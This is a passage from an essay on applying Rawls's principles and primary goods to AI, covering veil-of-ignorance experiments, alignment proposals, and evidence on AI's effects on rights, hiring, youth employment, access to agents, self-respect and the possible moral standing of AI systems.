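2. They must not harm people's opportunities to seek income and wealth. An organisation that uses AI in hiring, performance evaluation or education must reduce bias in the data and the algorithm and explain the results. If it cannot, it should not use AI for the purpose.
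3. Any inequalities that AI affects must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

In Westerstrand's example, a bank's lending software respects the liberties and is free of bias, but it still fails the third guideline if it mainly enriches the shareholders and does nothing for the least advantaged. The ranking leaves some conflicts within a single guideline unresolved. For example, mass surveillance might prevent assaults but threaten freedom of thought, and both concerns fall under the first guideline. Westerstrand also says the guidelines lack metrics for checking whether an organisation has met them.

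The dispute over firms has limited practical effect. On the coercive account, a bank has no duty to apply the difference principle itself, but the legislature must still write banking law with the worst-off in mind, and that law can regulate the bank's software. Gabriel also holds that AI outside the basic structure, such as search and recommendation systems, must be compatible with just institutions, even if the difference principle does not apply to it directly. Similarly, Rawls did not count the media as part of the basic structure, yet he held that they must operate in a way that protects the fair value of citizens' political liberties.

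### Choosing principles behind the veil

Gabriel takes Rawls's principles as given. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, asked in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023) what principles people would actually choose for an AI system if they did not know their own position.

The five studies recruited 2,508 people online, of whom 2,101 remained after exclusions. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees, in positions that ranged from severely disadvantaged to very productive. The other three members were bots, which participants took to be people except in study 4. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would help the players most disadvantaged at the start or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who were already doing well. Some chose before they learned their position and others chose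 afterwards.

| Study | Recruits | What was distinctive | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect (P = 0.21) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helps the worst-off. For example, if 20% of people who knew their position chose it, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 39% of those behind the veil did. The two large studies give the most reliable estimates. The odds ratio of 9.3 comes from a small sample, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 37.6.

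The researchers then gave participants new positions and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to lose by it, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and now stood to lose by it, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept theirs.

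In Study 5, however, the veil had no significant effect when participants saw bar charts of what each principle would do but no description that mentioned disadvantaged players. That description may have prompted people to think about fairness, although the sample of 235 may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. Weidinger and colleagues also did not offer mixed principles, which combine a guaranteed minimum for everyone with the goal of a higher total beyond that. Norman Frohlich and colleagues had found support for such principles in earlier experiments.

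The studies test a distributive rule, not Rawls's measure. The only good in them was harvested trees, so nobody had to decide whether a player with more trees but less respect was better or worse off.

### Later work on alignment

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling criticise two common views of AI alignment, the problem of deciding what goals or values to build into AI systems. One view is that AI should follow human intentions, and the other is that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither gives enough guidance when several parties are involved, and that both rest on the wrong kind of justification. For example, an assistant that helps a landlord draft an eviction notice serves the landlord, but the tenant has a claim too. Gabriel and Keeling propose that alignment means treating such claims fairly.

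*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which Gabriel also co-wrote, suggests that AI systems should approximate the agreements that the affected people would reach under ideal conditions. Working out such an agreement takes a lot of resources, so a system would often use a shortcut, such as a rule or a simulated negotiation. The paper mentions the veil of ignorance as another possibility.

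This proposal is further from Rawls than it sounds. Levine and colleagues' formal model selects the arrangement that maximises the product of everyone's gains in utility. If two people start level and one arrangement gives them gains of 2 and 12 while another gives them 4 and 5, the products are 24 and 20. The model therefore selects the first, although the second does more for the person who gains least. The model also counts utility, which Rawls rejected as a measure. Levine and colleagues present it as one of several ways to formalise their idea, and Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, propose a modified version that centres on impartial deliberation.

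Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, asks whether a language model could stand in for the person behind the veil of ignorance. People cannot really forget their class or sex, but a model has neither, and its training text includes the views of many kinds of people, which Neuman calls a "view from everywhere". However, that text over-represents educated, English-speaking writers, and developers may have trained the model to sound fair.

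To tell these possibilities apart, Neuman proposes asking a model to choose between policies when it has no assigned identity, when it is told it is rich or poor, and when it is told it does not know its position. Researchers could also describe invented groups, such as Orins and Belans, and then substitute familiar racial or religious labels. If the model's choice changes while all income and population figures stay the same, it is responding to the labels. The draft reports no results from these tests. Regardless of the results, Neuman would give models only an advisory role, because a model's recommendation cannot make a distribution legitimate.

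## What is known of AI's effects on each primary good

Researchers know more about AI's effects on employment than about its effects on any other part of Rawls's list. Payroll records track monthly employment in occupations where AI can do some of the work, while the evidence on rights, powers and self-respect comes mostly from individual cases. Even the employment figures do not measure the lifetime expectations of the least advantaged group, which is what Rawls asked about.

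### Rights and liberties

To judge whether an automated system respects the rule of law, an investigator has to find out how often it leads officials to treat people wrongly and which groups those mistakes affect. It also matters whether people can learn the reason for a decision and appeal it.

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The project is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists access to the model, and Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published their findings in June 2025. The city's engineers trained the model on past investigations and left out nationality and gender, but in testing it still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The engineers reweighted the training data to correct this. When the city tried the model on real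 applications in 2023, it was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. The model also did no better than human caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

Gabriel's duty to test systems before release would not have been enough here, because the corrected model went wrong only when it was used on real applicants. Error rates also do not measure much of what a citizen would care about, such as how intrusive an investigation is for someone who has done nothing wrong.

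### Opportunities

Assessing fair equality of opportunity requires comparing equally able people from different backgrounds. Outsiders can rarely do this because employers and software companies keep their hiring data private. Lawsuits sometimes make part of it public.

Derek Mobley, a black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform without success and that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday told the court that its software had been involved in 1.1 billion rejected applications over the period in question.

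The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone. The case matters for opportunity mainly because many employers can use the same software. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, but that helps little if the next hundred employers use the same flawed program.

A victory for Mobley would not address Rawls's main concern, because American employment law protects people from discrimination by age, race and disability, but not by class of origin. An auditor would need to know applicants' parents' occupations, which few employers ask about, to learn whether a miner's daughter has the same chance as an equally able lawyer's daughter.

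### Income and wealth

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, which processes payroll for American employers. Their sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks, and compared 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations with those in the other three.

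Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. If each group had started with 100 workers, the more exposed jobs would now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 in the less exposed jobs. Nearly half of this gap, which the study is known for, comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

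Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller one. Iscenko and Millet (2026) examined an earlier version of the study, which reported a 16% relative decline, and rejected AI as the explanation. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so it is hard to attribute to expensive borrowing alone. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

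French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Young people who already have a job may therefore be as secure as before, while those looking for one may wait longer.

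The Canadian evidence is weaker. A Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed jobs were to AI. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* describes a November 2026 study in which the agency reached that conclusion. But Statistics Canada did find a large fall in hiring for jobs that involve a lot of coding, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*. Bank of Canada economists found that unemployed people have had more trouble getting into highly exposed jobs, though workers already in those jobs have not lost or left them noticeably more often than others.

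In all three countries the signs of trouble are in hiring, and none shows a collapse in total employment. The French Treasury's (DG Trésor) *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect, because too little time has passed and firms have adopted AI only modestly.

### From a hiring gap to the least advantaged

Even if AI had caused the whole 19% gap, that would not show whether the least advantaged were worse off.

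The workers most exposed to AI are not necessarily the worst off. Software developers are highly exposed and often well paid. *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that women make up 63% of the 4.5 million most exposed employees in France, compared with 49.5% of all employees, and that accounting, administrative and secretarial staff are the most exposed. Some of these workers earn little, but they are not necessarily worse off than a part-time cleaner or someone who has never had a steady job. The ADP sample excludes part-time workers and has too few workers from shops, hotels and restaurants. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the weakness in Canada's youth labour market was concentrated among teenagers. By mid-2026, more than 20% of 15- to 19-year-olds in the labour force were unemployed, and a study of 22- to 25-year-olds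 would not include them.

The gap also does not show how AI affects people in the less exposed jobs. Suppose graduates who cannot find office work take jobs in shops, and shops stop hiring people who left school at 16. Employment in shops might still rise, and the gap would widen while the school-leavers lost out. If AI instead made shops more profitable, and they hired both graduates and school-leavers, the payroll figures for the two groups of jobs could be the same as in the first case, even though the least advantaged would have gained.

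Rawls compares expectations over a whole life. With less than four years of data, researchers cannot tell whether bookkeepers who get their first job a year late more often catch up by 30 or earn less for decades. The bookkeepers' expectations also depend on prices, taxes and public benefits, which a count of jobs does not include. To apply the difference principle, a researcher would have to follow people who start in the lowest positions, estimate their lifetime income, and compare it with what they could expect under other feasible policies.

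Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by the economists Manning and Aguirre on which groups are most exposed to AI and which would adapt more easily if they lost their jobs to it. A developer with savings and a wide choice of employers may be in less danger than a secretary with neither, even if AI can do the same share of each job.

### Powers, and access to AI agents

To measure AI's effect on the powers of office, researchers would need to record who makes decisions in firms and public bodies before and after they adopt AI, and whether junior staff lose discretion to a system that only senior managers can overrule.

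AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, give people a kind of power that needs no office. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, which Gabriel co-wrote, describe three ways in which people's access to agents can differ:

- **Availability** is whether someone can use an agent at all. A service may be on sale in a country and still be out of reach for people who cannot afford it or do not speak a language it supports.
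- **Quality** covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability and behavioural tendencies, and its access to tools such as databases and payment systems. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tools to matter most for inequality.
- **Quantity** is how many agents someone can run. Several cheap agents can sometimes outperform a better one, though the gains may shrink quickly if the agents are all alike.

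A person with many agents is more like an employer with a large staff than the owner of a better computer. Agents may also compete directly. If a landlord's agents negotiate rent with a tenant's agent, the rent depends partly on which agents the landlord can afford to run.

AI agents could widen or narrow inequality. Rich people might use expensive agents to get more out of hospitals and courts, or a free public agent might fill in benefit forms for people who now give up on them. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies likely to drive inequality remain largely unmeasured. They suggest tracking how many people use agents at each income level, and how far free agents lag behind premium ones on the same tasks.

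They also mention, as one promising idea, that access to agents could itself be a primary good. Under what they call universal basic agency, everyone would have a right to a useful agent, even if other people had better ones or more of them. The argument is that agents are all-purpose means. The same agent could help one person contest a parking fine and another plan a pilgrimage. The difference principle would require more than this guaranteed minimum, because it would allow the rich to have better agents only if that worked to the greatest benefit of the worst-off.

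In 2008, Jeroen van den Hoven and Emma Rooksby similarly argued that access to information belongs among the primary goods, because people need information to form and revise a plan of life.

Information has a strong claim to be a primary good under Rawls's later test, which asks what people need as citizens. A voter who cannot find out what the government is doing can hardly judge whether it is just. But free speech and fair access to education already secure much of what van den Hoven and Rooksby want.

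Agents have a weaker claim to be added to the list of primary goods. Suppose two citizens have the same liberties, opportunities, income and standing, but only one has an agent. If public offices and employers deal equally well with both, the citizen without an agent lacks a convenience, much like someone without a car. If the housing office answers agents in seconds but keeps human callers waiting for a week, the two have unequal opportunities, which the existing list already covers. An agent that someone buys or receives from the state also counts as wealth in Rawls's broad sense.

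Access to agents therefore looks like a means to goods already on the list, so listing it separately would count the same advantage twice. A government would still have good reason to monitor access. If most people come to need an agent to claim a benefit or apply for a job, those without one will have fewer opportunities, and it would be better to identify gaps in access before public offices redesign their services around agents.

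### Self-respect and meaningful work

Rawls came to connect self-respect closely with work. In his introduction to the 1996 paperback edition of *Political Liberalism*, he said that people who lack long-term security and the opportunity for meaningful work lose their self-respect and their sense of being members of society rather than merely caught in it. He therefore wanted society to act as employer of last resort. On this view, a government that fully replaced a laid-off worker's wages would still owe her the chance of a job.

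This lets an evaluator measure whether people who want decent work can find it, how secure that work is, and whether they have any say in how they do it. The hiring figures are relevant to the first question, but they do not distinguish a job that uses a person's abilities from one that consists of checking a machine's output all day.

There is little direct evidence on how AI affects workers' sense of worth. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 people, who did a work-like task with or without generative AI and then a different task without it. AI improved the work on the first task, but people who had used it reported less intrinsic motivation and more boredom on the second. Motivation during a short experiment is very different from a settled sense of one's own worth. Rawls's measure also does not count feelings, though the experiments could help show which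 working arrangements support self-respect.

### Is respect something to distribute?

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Iris Marion Young argued that theories like Rawls's mistakenly treat rights, power and self-respect as things people have in larger or smaller amounts, when they are matters of how people relate to one another. In 2017 Anna Lauren Hoffmann made a related criticism of scholars who had applied Rawls to information technology. She argued that they had concentrated on how goods such as information are distributed and had paid too little attention to self-respect.

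Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, apply this criticism to systems that produce text and images. They cite research on image searches that found women described as "smiling" or "beautiful" and men as "leaders" or "engineers". No one in such a case has lost a loan or a job. Many AI researchers would try to make the descriptions more accurate, but Engelmann and Susser think this is inadequate, because members of a group often disagree about what is accurate, and an accurate picture can still help keep the group subordinate. If most senior engineers in a country are men, a system that always draws them as men is roughly accurate but may still discourage girls from applying. Engelmann and Susser prefer the philosopher Nancy Fraser's standard, which is whether people can participate in society as equals.

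A Rawlsian can reply that the list includes only the social bases of self-respect, not self-respect itself. Equal voting rights, for example, are a public fact about institutions rather than a quantity of esteem, and we can ask who has them. This answers the charge that Rawls mistakes a relation for a thing. It also brings him close to Fraser, who is concerned with people's public standing rather than hurt feelings.

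The reply works best when an institution demeans people. If a welfare office uses a chatbot that is curt with claimants who write in a particular dialect, the office is failing to treat them as equals, and Rawls's measure applies directly. The measure is much less useful for assessing millions of stereotyped pictures of women that private users generate for themselves. No single picture reduces a particular woman's share of any primary good, and an image generator is not obviously part of the basic structure. Fraser's question applies directly to the pictures, whereas a Rawlsian has to show that they have changed how institutions treat people.

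### Could AI systems hold primary goods?

The evidence above concerns AI's effects on people's shares of primary goods. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether a future AI system could itself be owed a share. They argue that a system could have the two moral powers, which Rawls considers sufficient for equal standing, without being sentient.

The capacity for a conception of the good is the harder of the two powers to attribute to an AI system, since it seems odd to speak of the good of something that feels nothing. In reply, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give the example of an artist who is devoted to her work and does not care whether she is happy. She plainly has a conception of the good, although it does not refer to her feelings. They think a system would have one too if it could form a stable view of what it values, revise that view and reliably act on it. They also think that no present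 system has the two powers, and that future systems will probably acquire them only if developers deliberately build them in.

They also draw support from Rawls's choice of measure. On their reading, he counts primary goods instead of satisfaction partly because the state should not inspect its citizens' inner lives. A state that required proof of feeling before granting anyone a share would be inspecting inner lives.

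The argument is persuasive for someone who already accepts Rawls's later theory. Others will take it as a reason to reject his conception of the person, arguing that a being that can't feel anything as good or bad has no stake in how much it receives. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider this response defensible, but they think it gives up too much, because it would base political standing on a theory of the mind that reasonable citizens dispute.

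They do not propose giving artificial persons the same package of goods as human beings. An artificial person would have no use for health care, though it might need someone to maintain its hardware. It could also copy itself, merge the copies and survive indefinitely. If every copy were entitled to an equal share, an artificial person could increase its total share by making more copies. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a lifetime for a being that can be restored from a backup.
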